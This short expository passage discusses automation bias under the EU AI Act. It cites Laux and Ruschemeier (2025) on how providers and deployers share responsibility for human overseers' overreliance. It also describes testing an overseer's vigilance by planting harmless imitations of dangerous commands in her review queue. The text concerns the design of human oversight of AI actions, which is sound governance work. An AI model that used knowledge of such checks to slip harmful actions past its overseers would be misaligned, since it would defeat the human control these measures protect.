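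In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act divides responsibility for overreliance unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. A provider can warn an overseer about overreliance, but the company that employs her decides how many requests she sees in a shift. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors she must catch. A company can measure how many errors she catches, much as Anthropic did, by occasionally adding a harmless imitation of a dangerous command to her queue and recording whether she stops it.
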